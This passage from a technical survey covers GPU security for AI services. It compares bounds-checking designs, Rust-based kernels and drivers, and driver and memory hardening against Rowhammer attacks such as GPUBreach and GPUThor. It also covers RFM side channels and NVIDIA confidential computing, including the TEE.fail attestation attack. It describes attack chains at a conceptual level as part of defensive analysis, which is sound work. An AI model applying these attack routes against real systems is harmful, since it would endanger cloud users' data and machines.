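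Singh and colleagues list no results for the CUDA 13.1 option, which would probably score higher because it targets overflows into neighbouring buffers. They also list none for cuCatch, CuSafe or any hardware design, so the claim that CuSafe has the best coverage still depends on its developers' own tests.

### Bounds checks in hardware

#### GPUShield

GPUShield, a 2022 design by Lee, Kim and colleagues, keeps each buffer's address limits in a table in global memory. The driver gives each buffer a random number and stores it, encrypted, in the pointer's upper bits. When a warp accesses memory, the hardware uses that number to find the limits. It then checks only the lowest and highest addresses the warp will access, so one check covers up to 32 threads.

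A short number seemed sufficient because the 145 benchmarks the researchers examined used 6.5 buffers on average and never more than 34. But seven spare bits can distinguish only 128 buffers, and three of the GPU kernels that Ibn Ziad and colleagues studied had over a thousand available. GPUShield also fixes its table when a GPU kernel starts, so the table doesn't reflect memory that the program allocates or frees during the run.

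GPUShield has a reported average slowdown of 0.8%. When Lee, Chung and colleagues simulated it to compare it with Let-Me-In, two programs ran 42.5% and 24.0% slower because the limits they needed were often missing from GPUShield's cache.

They also describe its protection of local memory as coarse, because it checks the stack as one region. It would not catch an overflow from a local array into the return address on the same stack, which is how Guo and colleagues took control of a thread.

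#### GPUArmor

GPUArmor, by researchers at NVIDIA, has no fixed limit on the number of buffers. It keeps their bounds in a search tree in GPU memory and adds an eight-entry cache to each SM. The compiler inserts one new instruction that finds a buffer's bounds and another that checks each access against them.

To catch uses of freed memory, GPUArmor also puts a random seven-bit tag in each pointer and in the buffer's record. When the program frees the buffer, the record gets a special tag that no valid pointer has. If a new buffer takes over the memory, it gets a new random tag. Two of the 128 possible tags are reserved, so an old pointer matches the new tag by chance with probability

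1 / 126 ≈ 0.8%

This would catch nearly every accidental error but would give less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If the tag were chosen at random for each attempt, the attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within 87 attempts. GPUArmor lets developers choose whether a program stops or continues after an error, and stopping is safer.

Ibn Ziad and colleagues simulated GPUArmor on the A100's chip design and measured an average slowdown of 8%. Most of this came from the new instructions interfering with the compiler's other optimisations, and without that effect the slowdown was 2.3%. The slowdown was 65% in a stress test where neighbouring threads all used different buffers.

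These figures may not apply to AI, since the 28 workloads covered scientific computing, 5G decoding and graphics but no neural networks. None used local memory, so the researchers concentrated on global and shared memory and recommended software checks for local arrays. An AI service would need those checks too, to stop attacks like the one by Guo and colleagues.

#### How the designs compare

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Average slowdown | Extra memory |
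|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUShield | Overflows between global buffers | Uses of freed memory, and overflows within a thread's stack | 0.8% | 16 bytes per buffer |
| Let-Me-In | Overflows between buffers in all three memory spaces, and some uses of freed memory | Copied pointers to freed memory | 0.22% | 18.7% |
| GPUArmor | Overflows between global or shared buffers, and most uses of freed memory | HMM memory, and an occasional matching tag | 8% | 0.0005% |

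None of these designs runs on a commercially available GPU. The slowdowns were measured with different programs and simulators, so the table does not show that GPUArmor's slowdown would be 36 times Let-Me-In's on the same model.

All three miss an overflow from one field of a structure into the next, because both fields belong to the same buffer. Ibn Ziad and colleagues cite an estimate that such errors make up about 1% of those observed on CPUs. They can still be serious if the next field is a function pointer.

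Another proposal, implicit memory tagging (IMT), encodes each buffer's tag in the memory's error-correction bits. This requires no extra storage, but the GPU can miss a wrong tag if the data also contain a bit error. Ibn Ziad and colleagues warn that an attacker could use Rowhammer to cause such errors.

### Restricting jumps and protecting code

WarpGuard, the prototype by Santos-Grueiro, can stop an attacker from taking control of a program that contains a memory error. It checks the return or jump that would use the corrupted address, but does not prevent the overflow itself.

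WarpGuard analyses a program's machine code as it loads. For each return it can protect, it keeps an authenticated record of where execution should continue. For each indirect jump, it tries to list the permitted destinations. If an address doesn't match, WarpGuard stops the program before the jump. It needs neither source code nor new hardware.

Santos-Grueiro classified 51,621 places in 77 CUDA binaries where the machine code determines what runs next, including 1,343 returns. WarpGuard does not protect all of them. An attacker can also replace one permitted destination with another, or overwrite model weights without redirecting a thread. An attacker can even shut the service down by deliberately triggering WarpGuard's check.

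WarpGuard also assumes that the attacker can't change the program's code. In tests by Guo and colleagues, code pages were writable, so an attacker could overwrite the checks unless NVIDIA updated its driver to make those pages read-only.

Full W^X, which also needs new hardware, would stop the GPU from running machine code hidden in a request. This would have blocked code injection, the most damaging version of the attack on model weights.

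W^X keeps out new code, but it would not stop ROP, which runs only existing code. W^X and WarpGuard therefore work best together, because WarpGuard limits how an attacker can reuse that code. W^X also would not stop an overflow that reaches the weights directly. Nor would it stop GPUBreach, because an attacker who can rewrite page table entries can change the permissions in them.

### Memory-safe languages

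Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects many memory errors before a program runs. Its central rule is that a piece of data may have one writer or any number of readers, but not both at once. Ordinary GPU programming breaks this protection, because launching a GPU kernel turns the host's checked references into plain pointers.

*Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to GPU kernels with cuTile Rust, a system from NVIDIA and Hugging Face. The host divides the output into separate pieces and gives each thread block exclusive access to one piece. All blocks may read the inputs, but none may change them. The host cannot use or free the output until the GPU has finished with it.

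The paper's example is a bug in a GPU kernel that rearranges a language model's attention data. The programmer leaves one coordinate out of the destination, so several blocks write to the same place. The program compiles and runs, but at least 98% of the output is wrong. Safe cuTile Rust prevents this mistake because each block writes to its assigned piece, and the programmer doesn't specify a destination.

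Rust cannot prove every access safe in advance, so some bounds checks remain. The compiler moves them to where they add the least overhead. In one attention kernel with nine checks, the compiler proved three unnecessary and moved two to the host, which runs them once before launch. It placed the other four just before the inner loop, so they run once instead of on each of its 256 iterations.

| GPU kernel, on an RTX 5090 | Slowdown with every check in place | Slowdown after moving checks |
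|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 17% | None measured |
| Attention | 22% | 2% |

Elibol and colleagues also describe Grout, a program that runs Qwen3 language models. Of its 25 GPU kernels, 22 are entirely safe Rust. The other three contain six lines marked "unsafe", which the programmer must check by hand. On an RTX 5090, Grout generated up to 171 tokens per second for one user, compared with 164 for vLLM.

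Grout isn't entirely memory-safe because, like vLLM, it passes some of its largest matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, which Rust doesn't check. The researchers measured Grout's speed before making some safety fixes to the host software, so current speeds may differ.

These tools are still new. AI Beat (2026) describes cuda-oxide, another NVIDIA compiler for writing GPU kernels in Rust, as experimental at its first release in May 2026. In September, NVIDIA announced wider support for Rust, which it expects to develop "into 2027 and beyond" (*Introducing CUDA Rust*, 2026). Existing CUDA C++ code has to be rewritten in Rust to benefit from these tools.

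### Silicon, compiler or driver?

| Defence | What it requires | Works on existing GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard memcheck | No changes to the program | Yes, for testing |
| CUDA 13.1 checking option | Recompiling the program | Yes, for testing |
| cuCatch | A modified compiler | Yes |
| CuSafe | Additional software | Yes |
| GPUShield | New silicon, a modified driver and compiler support | No |
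| Let-Me-In | New silicon, a modified compiler and a new memory allocator | No |
| GPUArmor | New silicon and a modified compiler | No |
| WarpGuard | Software that adds checks as a program loads | Yes, as a prototype |
| Read-only code pages | A driver update | Yes, once NVIDIA releases one |
| Full W^X | New silicon and a driver update | No |
| cuTile Rust | Rewriting GPU kernels | Yes |

Making code pages read-only is the only one of these changes that researchers have shown to need just a driver update. NVIDIA could probably add checks like WarpGuard's to its driver too, because the driver already loads every program's machine code.

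Defences that require recompiling also depend on NVIDIA, because its customers don't have the source code of closed libraries such as cuBLAS. A version of GPUArmor that works without recompiling would cover those libraries at a simulated slowdown of 2.2%. It relies more on tags, so it would miss about 0.8% of overflows that jump to a non-adjacent buffer.

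## How can the driver and the memory chips be hardened?

NVIDIA could probably block the known page-table attacks with a driver update, even on cards it has already sold. Preventing the bit flips themselves would take new hardware, according to The Next Web. But an attacker needs several more steps to turn a flip into control of the GPU or the host, and most of those steps depend on how the driver behaves.

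### Keeping page tables away from user data

Page-table attacks work only if the attacker's rows are next to a page table. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver prevent this by keeping all page tables in a fixed part of memory, apart from user data.

The reserved area could be small. Mapping all 48 gigabytes of an RTX A6000 in 4-kilobyte pages takes about 12.6 million entries of 8 bytes each, or 96 megabytes, which is 0.2% of the card's memory. GDDRHammer needed many more entries because it mapped the same memory repeatedly. When the reserved area is full, the driver would have to refuse further mapping requests instead of taking more space from the common pool.

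The driver also has to leave a gap between page tables and user data, and the right size depends on the memory chip. Hu and colleagues found that the rows on an A6000 are not physically arranged in numerical order. The neighbours of a weak row had numbers between 1 and 7 away, and rows more than 20 away never caused a flip. This arrangement let them hammer a page table from both sides, even though its address did not lie between those of their own pages. A gap of 20 rows would have been enough on this card, but other chips may need a different gap.

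Isolation leaves one theoretical gap, an attack like PTHammer, which makes a CPU's MMU read some page tables so often that bits flip in the page tables beside them. Lin and colleagues consider this harder on a GPU because its memory takes longer to respond.

The driver could also place page tables at random locations, which would especially hinder GPUThor's attack on cards with ECC on. Once ECC detects an error, the attacker can't allocate any more memory, so the target page table must already be where the altered entry will point. Lin and colleagues could predict that location because the driver allocates memory in the same order each time when only one user has the card. They caused 94 detected errors in four banks of an A6000, and 26 of them changed a page number in a usable way.

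Another option is to stop programs from obtaining small pages, which GPUBreach used to fill a region with page-table entries. Without them, the attack would need 16 to 256 times as much memory. But access to data shared between host and GPU could take up to 256 times longer, and GDDRHammer would still work because it used ordinary 2-megabyte pages.

None of these changes protects another user's model weights, which may still be next to the attacker's rows. To protect them, the driver would have to keep each user's memory apart from everyone else's. Systems such as Siloz and Citadel do this for CPUs, and they could work on GPUs if NVIDIA's driver supported them.

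### Checking page-table entries

A message authentication code is a short number calculated from some data and a secret key. The GPU could store one with each page-table entry and recalculate it whenever the MMU reads that entry from memory. If a bit had flipped, the two codes would differ and the GPU would not use the entry. An attacker could still make a program fail by flipping bits, but could not reach anyone else's memory. Lin and colleagues expect such codes to stop GPUBreach completely.

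The entries may already have room for a code. Each entry's page number has 46 bits, enough for 2<sup>58</sup> bytes of memory, but a 48-gigabyte card needs only 24 of them. If the other 22 bits held the code, a random change would pass the check about once in 4 million attempts. Entries that point to host memory would have fewer spare bits.

This check needs new hardware, because the MMU reads page tables without involving the driver. The driver could occasionally compare the tables with its own copy on the host, but that would usually be too late. In one version of GPUThor, the attack went from an altered entry to root in less than a millisecond. The overhead of authentication codes on a GPU is unknown. The TLB should reduce it, since the GPU would check an entry only when the TLB did not already hold the translation.

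### Treating the GPU's messages as untrusted

GPUBreach gained root because the driver used numbers from GPU-written messages without checking them. Lin and colleagues propose that the driver copy each message to memory the GPU cannot reach and check it there before using it. If the driver checked the original instead, an attacker's GPU kernel could change the message between the check and the use.

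A single check in the driver that a message occupies no more than 16 slots would have stopped the main exploit. The reports of failed memory accesses have over a dozen fields that need similar checks. These checks should take little time compared with sending a message between the GPU and the host. Most of the work is in finding every place that needs one, since the researchers found dozens by hand and may have missed some.

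GPUThor has two routes to root with ECC on, and the same message checks would block only the first. If ECC misses an error, the GPU keeps running, and the attacker can use the GPUBreach exploit even with the IOMMU on. If ECC detects the error, the GPU soon stops. Lin and colleagues reached root before it stopped only with the IOMMU off, by writing directly to the operating-system kernel's memory. The host therefore also needs the IOMMU on to block this second route.

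It is unclear whether NVIDIA has added the missing checks since Lin and colleagues tested version 580 of the driver. Posts on the NVIDIA Developer Forums show people using version 620 in late November 2026.

### Open source code and the system processor

NVIDIA publishes the source code for a version of its Linux driver's privileged part. The GPUBreach researchers modified this code to see where the driver places page tables, and they found the unchecked values by reading it. Access to the code also lets outsiders find such flaws and report them before an attacker uses them.

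NVIDIA has also made the GSP harder to avoid. According to a user's forum post, *Driver 580 GSP firmware crash (Xid 120/154) on RTX 3070 Mobile*, owners of Ampere cards could turn the GSP off in driver version 535 but not in version 580. Moving work to the GSP reduces the amount of privileged code on the host, but the driver then depends on messages from the GSP, which GPUBreach forged. The GSP's software is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect it as they can the open driver.

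### Nova and other drivers in Rust

Nova is a Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs that have a GSP, and its developers are writing it in Rust. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes two parts: Nova-Core, which controls the card through the GSP, and Nova-DRM, which gives ordinary programs access to the card. When virtual machines share a card, each can run its own copy of both parts, so the host needs less driver code, which matters because a driver crash there is far more serious than one inside a single virtual machine.

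Nova has taken time to develop. It's FOSS's *Nvidia Driver Written in Rust Could Arrive With Linux Kernel 6.15* described the first version, from 2025, as a bare-bones driver that was not ready for production. In June 2026 the developers were on their 12th version of the changes needed to support Hopper and Blackwell cards, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver*. Nouveau, the older open-source driver that Nova is meant to replace, already supported both. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* lists improvements for Hopper, Blackwell and vGPU among the changes planned for Linux 7.3, and some people were using that kernel by late November.

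Nova is a successor to Nouveau, not to the driver NVIDIA supplies for CUDA, so it does not yet protect AI servers. A separate project, Nvdriver, suggests that a Rust driver could work with NVIDIA's existing software. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) reports that the driver uses NVIDIA's own user-level libraries and that its developer measured it running at 95% to 123% of the official driver's speed. The developer used Anthropic's Claude to help work out how NVIDIA's driver handles calls. Nvdriver appeared only at the start of December 2026, and the speed measurements don't show how secure it is.

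#### What Rust would fix

Rust would have prevented the buffer overflow in GPUBreach. If safe Rust code tries to copy 17 slots into a 16-slot buffer, it stops with an error and leaves the neighbouring pointers intact. An attacker might still be able to crash the driver.

Rust also prevents most uses of freed memory. NVIDIA disclosed a flaw of this kind in its display driver in May 2026. A customer's forum post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10.

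However, Rust's compiler checks only the driver's code, while the GPU can write to host memory independently. The Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH v7 0/4] gpu*, a set of changes to Nova from May 2026, describes how the GSP kept running after Linux unloaded the driver and could still access memory that the operating system had since reused. Rust did not prevent this, so the developers had to add steps that leave the GPU in a clean state.

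A driver written in Rust still has to copy and check the GPU's messages. The GPU could change a value between two reads by the driver, and bounds checks alone would not catch a false value that is within the permitted range.

### Counting activations in memory

Refresh management (RFM) could narrow the gaps in target row refresh that GPUThor exploits, because it gives the chip extra time to protect its rows when a bank is busy. Nazaraliyev and colleagues explain that a counter records the activations in each bank or part of a bank, and that it has two thresholds:

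1. At the first threshold, the memory controller can send a command that lets the chip refresh rows at risk. This lowers the count.
2. If the controller delays and the count reaches the second threshold, the bank accepts no more activations until a refresh or an RFM command lowers the count.

This limits how long an attacker can hammer before the chip responds. But the counter covers many rows, so the chip still needs a separate way to find the aggressors, and decoys might still hide them.

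Per-row activation counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter. When a row's count reaches a threshold, the chip signals the memory controller, which must then allow time for extra refreshes. Decoys should no longer work, because activating them doesn't affect the aggressor's count. Lin and colleagues expect PRAC to eliminate Rowhammer, but nobody has measured its overhead on a GPU. One likely source of overhead is updating a counter at every activation.

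#### Standards and products

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, introduced RFM in 2020. Its standards for GDDR6, HBM3 and DDR5 all include the feature, but Hu and colleagues report that the memory controllers of CPUs with DDR5 don't use it.

Some GPUs appear to use RFM. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured the delays it causes on an RTX 3070 Ti, an RTX 3080 and two RTX 4060 cards. Lin and colleagues suggest that RFM may be one reason GPUThor failed on GDDR6X cards. Differences in target row refresh could also explain the failure, so it is only weak evidence that RFM works.

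GDDR7 and HBM3 support on-die ECC. Per-row activation counting (PRAC) is part of the newer DDR5 specifications, but none of these research teams reports it in GDDR7 or HBM, so a newer GPU may not have it.

#### How attackers can abuse refresh management

*Not so Refreshing*, by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, shows that RFM can also help an attacker. Programs on the same card share memory banks, so they also share the counters. An attacker who keeps accessing a bank can measure the delays when its counter reaches a threshold, which happens sooner if another program is also using the bank.

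On NVIDIA's GeForce cards, the researchers used these delays to identify which CUDA application another user was running, with an F1 score of up to 95%. They also identified which 3D character someone was drawing in Blender, with a score of up to 98%. Two cooperating programs could exchange more than 50 kilobytes per second through one bank.

The problem can extend to the CPU when the CPU and GPU share memory. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer with shared LPDDR5 memory, a GPU program identified which of 50 websites a user had opened in a browser running on the CPU, with a score of 92.1%.

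An attacker can also block a bank by pushing its counter to the second threshold. On an RTX 4060, a program with only 192 threads did this while another user ran a Blender benchmark. The benchmark took 1 hour and 52 minutes instead of 23 minutes.

These attacks are less serious than Rowhammer, which RFM is meant to prevent. They reveal which program is running or slow it down, whereas Rowhammer can give an attacker control of the whole machine. RFM is still worth having, but users who don't trust each other need separate counters. MIG may provide them, but NVIDIA offers it on only a few data-centre cards.

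Rubix, a research design, avoids blocking. It encrypts memory addresses to spread accesses over many rows, which reduces the number of heavily used rows by a factor of 100 to 1,000. PRAC might have the same weakness as RFM, since it also makes the memory controller pause for extra refreshes.

### Stronger error correction

Chipkill is a form of ECC designed to recover data even when a whole memory chip fails, so it can correct several flips at once if they are all in the same chip. It doesn't suit GPUs with GDDR memory well because each chip has its own channel to the processor, so the GPU would have to spread each piece of data over several chips and read from all of them at every access. Even the current ECC uses some memory, slows the GPU somewhat and takes up to 12% of the bandwidth, according to Hu and colleagues.

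A stronger error-correcting code would help because several flips rarely land in the same piece of data. If GPUThor's flips on the A5000 had been scattered at random, about two 16-byte pieces in each gigabyte would have had three flips, which the present ECC can miss, and only about 0.003 would have had four. In that case, a code that detected every triple flip would make silent errors about 700 times rarer.

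A better attack could cancel that gain. Four-flip errors increase with the fourth power of the number of flips, so ten times as many flips would cause about 10,000 times as many of these errors. Real flips may also cluster, since the researchers found two triple flips in four banks, where random scattering would average 0.5.

Starting with the A100, NVIDIA's data-centre cards can respond to a detected error by stopping only the affected program, so one user's hammering need not interrupt everyone else's work. This does not help with silent errors, which the GPU does not detect.

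### What can reach cards already sold

| Change | Known or likely cost | Works on cards already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Separate area for page tables | About 0.2% of memory, or more with repeated mappings | Yes, with a driver update |
| Random placement of page tables | Not measured | Yes, with a driver update |
| No small pages | Up to 256 times slower access to shared data | Yes, with a driver update |
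| Checks on messages from the GPU | Not measured, but probably small | Yes, with a driver update |
| Driver written in Rust | Years of development | Yes |
| Authentication codes on page-table entries | Not measured on GPUs | No |
| RFM | Delays that leak information | Only if the memory and its controller already support it |
| PRAC | Not measured on GPUs | No |
| Chipkill or similar ECC | Memory, bandwidth and speed | No |

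Message checks are the best place to start because they are small changes to code NVIDIA already maintains, and they would close the only demonstrated route from Rowhammer to root on a host with the IOMMU on. Separating page tables requires larger changes to the driver's memory allocator, but it would also protect other users' data on the card from page-table attacks.

New memory features take much longer to reach users. CPU makers were still not using RFM years after JEDEC standardised it. Even if GPU makers adopted PRAC now, owners of today's GDDR6 cards would benefit only after replacing them.

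## Does confidential computing protect AI workloads on GPUs?

Confidential computing protects an AI workload well against a cloud operator who attacks through software, but not against one who can attach a recording device to the server's memory. On NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, it is meant to stop the host from reading a model's weights or its users' prompts, and a well-tuned server loses only a few per cent of its speed. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted the secret keys used to prove to customers that a machine is protected. Confidential computing also does not stop a remote user who exploits a bug in the model server, because the server runs inside the protected area.

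### The design on Hopper GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs. This requires a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine (VM), using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the host's software never receives. The customer's model server runs inside the VM, and so does the GPU driver, which the operator would otherwise control.

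*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) outlines how the VM and GPU start up together. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs many of the details from NVIDIA's patents and open driver code, and from experiments on an H100.

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
2. The GPU starts firmware signed by NVIDIA and turns on a firewall. This blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region that covers most of its memory.
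3. The operator starts the confidential VM and assigns the GPU to it. The driver inside the VM agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, and the two derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
4. The VM requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it.
5. If the report is valid, the VM marks the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs can run.
6. When the customer has finished, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before anyone else can use it.

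#### Attestation

Attestation is signed proof of a machine's hardware and firmware. NVIDIA fuses a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which it uses to sign a report containing up to 64 hashes (digital fingerprints) of its firmware and settings. The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates, and that the hashes match the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.

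The CPU produces a similar report about the VM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how a customer can withhold the key to an encrypted model until both reports pass. The operator then stores only encrypted weights, and only a machine that passes attestation can decrypt them.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a valid attestation report doesn't show where the machine is, and that consumer cards don't support attestation.

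#### Encrypted transfers

The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the two exchange data through a "bounce buffer", a region of ordinary host memory that both can access. To send a prompt, software in the VM encrypts it and puts it in the buffer. The GPU copies it, decrypts it and stores it in the protected region. The GPU returns results the same way.

The operator can see the buffer but not decrypt its contents. Each message also carries an authentication tag, so the receiver can detect any change. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so an old message fails the check if someone resends it.

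#### The GPU's own memory

NVIDIA does not encrypt the data in the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be unencrypted there for the GPU to process them. Yin and Wang (2026) also write in *The Serialized Bridge* that a firewall, rather than encryption, protects this memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) call the memory encrypted, but they measured speed and did not test the protection.

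Someone who could connect directly to the memory chips would therefore see weights and prompts unencrypted. NVIDIA does not claim to stop such attacks. They would be difficult on a Hopper GPU, because the HBM is in the same package as the processor, and opening the package would probably destroy it. The packaging gives less protection on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card that also supports confidential computing, because its GDDR7 chips are outside the processor's package.

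### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data take between the VM and an H100. They used a server with AMD CPUs and assigned one GPU to one VM.

| Route | What the host can see or change | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP, the GPU's management processor | Message headers and queue positions | The host can follow the driver's activity, and might repeat, reorder or drop commands |
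| The driver's memory transfers | How long each one takes | Large transfers stand out from small ones |
| Reports of memory faults | A counter | The host learns when a fault occurs |
| Set-up of unified memory | Queue pointers and completion signals | The host might redirect the GPU to other commands, though a signature check should reject altered ones |
| Memory wiping | Commands and completion signals | The host can watch the wiping and might forge a signal that it has finished |
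| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

These leaks reveal information about the workload, but none gave the researchers a prompt or a model's weights. The path in the last row matters most to an AI company because it carries weights, prompts and GPU kernels. The software that protects this path is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could see which keys it requested but had to infer how it used them.

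The exposure in the first row may be more serious than it looks, because the exposed headers include a count of the slots each message occupies. GPUBreach raised a count of this kind to overflow a buffer in NVIDIA's driver. A hostile host might be able to do the same to the driver inside a confidential VM, unless the driver now checks the count. Gu and colleagues did not report such an attack.

The firewall also has small gaps. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's register space from the host, and 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what most registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether these gaps are harmless. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

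### Blackwell, Rubin and AMD

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. On Hopper, NVIDIA's "Protected PCIe" mode gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them, and extends attestation to the switches. The mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, so anyone who can tap the links can read the data. It also relies on nobody else using the links, so a customer who needs two GPUs has to take all eight.

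Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so an operator can divide an eight-GPU server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs and give each group to a different customer's VM. Yin and Wang ran two such VMs side by side on a B300 server, and each detected only its own two GPUs. Within one VM, the GPUs exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second.

Attestation does not yet cover all of this arrangement. Fabric Manager, which runs on the host, sets the routes between GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check the GPUs and the health of the links, but not Fabric Manager or the routes it has set. The customer still has to trust the operator for both.

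Blackwell's hardware can also work without the bounce buffer. Once the VM has verified the GPU, a standard called TDISP would let the GPU access the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted bus, but the CPU, operating system and driver must also support it. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers, and that Linux gained only initial support for TDISP in February 2026.

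Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area from a server to a rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 treats 72 GPUs, 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs and the links between them as one security domain. VentureBeat lists its NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, twice that of the equivalent Blackwell rack. NVIDIA promises nearly the same speed with encryption as without it, but the published measurements discussed here cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

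AMD mainly supplies the CPU in these systems. Its SEV-SNP technology can protect the VM that uses an NVIDIA GPU, and its SEV-TIO is the counterpart to Intel's technology for direct access by trusted devices. None of these studies tested a confidential mode on an AMD GPU, so the protections and speeds reported for NVIDIA may not apply to AMD's accelerators.

### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured a 0.2% performance loss in matrix multiplication. The slowdown comes from communication between the VM and the GPU, and between GPUs, so its size depends heavily on the software. All the tests in this table used Intel CPUs with TDX.

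| Source | GPUs | Model and software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | One H200 | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM | 11% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM with default scheduling | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | The same, with one scheduling option turned off | 9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, ten prompt and answer lengths | 1.2% (median), 6.5% at worst |
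| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | The same | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but its own results reached that level in only two of 14 settings, with an average loss of 3.9%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala, so all three sets of measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once, so the large performance losses they measured are more useful than the small differences between rows.

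Asad and Grunseid trace much of the loss to launching GPU kernels. Each launch takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because the command is encrypted. In one test, vLLM made about 185 launches for each step of text generation, which adds

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Programmers can avoid most of this increase by recording many GPU kernels as a single "CUDA graph" and launching them together.

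Yin and Wang found a different main cause on the B300. Nearly all of the slowdown came from 1,138 small copies to the GPU, each of which took about 1.4 milliseconds longer. The two teams used different models and versions of vLLM, so both explanations may be right. vLLM and SGLang also try to copy data while the GPU is calculating, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for each copy. The SGLang patches move that wait to a separate thread.

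Confidential computing can slow down loading a model more than running it. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300 GPU with confidential computing enabled. A loader that sent the data through several encrypted channels at once took 8.4 seconds.

#### Training

Confidential computing slows training more on several GPUs than on one because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid measured the time per training step on eight B200s.

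| Model and number format | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, bfloat16 | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

The paper's headline figure of 10 to 13% leaves out the 8-bit result. When four GPUs added up their results over encrypted links, the transfer rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is a drop of 16%, not the 10% the paper reports. None of the tests covered training across several servers, where confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between network cards and GPUs that large clusters use.

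### TEE.fail and physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU side of the design. They placed a device on the connection between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device was built from off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $1,000.

The CPU's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always encrypts to the same value. Intel (2025) explains that an attacker can use this to build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the original data, which works when the data has few possible values. The researchers used such patterns to recover secret keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. In some cases, these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

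An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that an unprotected VM is protected. The customer will also expect a report from the GPU. According to the press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD, and Intel*, the researchers "borrowed" a genuine report from another GPU, which is possible because NVIDIA's GPU reports are not tied to a particular VM. The customer then sends prompts or a model's decryption key to an unprotected machine.

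TEE.fail did not extract a key from the GPU or read its protected memory. Tying each GPU report to one VM would stop attackers from borrowing reports, but probably wouldn't prevent the whole attack. An attacker with a stolen CPU key could still connect a genuine confidential GPU to a fake confidential VM. The GPU's report would be accurate, but the attacker would control the VM that holds the keys to the GPU's traffic.

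An attacker could also extract a key from a server they own and use it to impersonate a protected machine elsewhere. Physical security at a reputable cloud company therefore helps only if the customer knows that their data are going there, which attestation does not show.

#### How the vendors replied

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel likewise still treats such attacks as out of scope, and lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms the researchers extended their work to.

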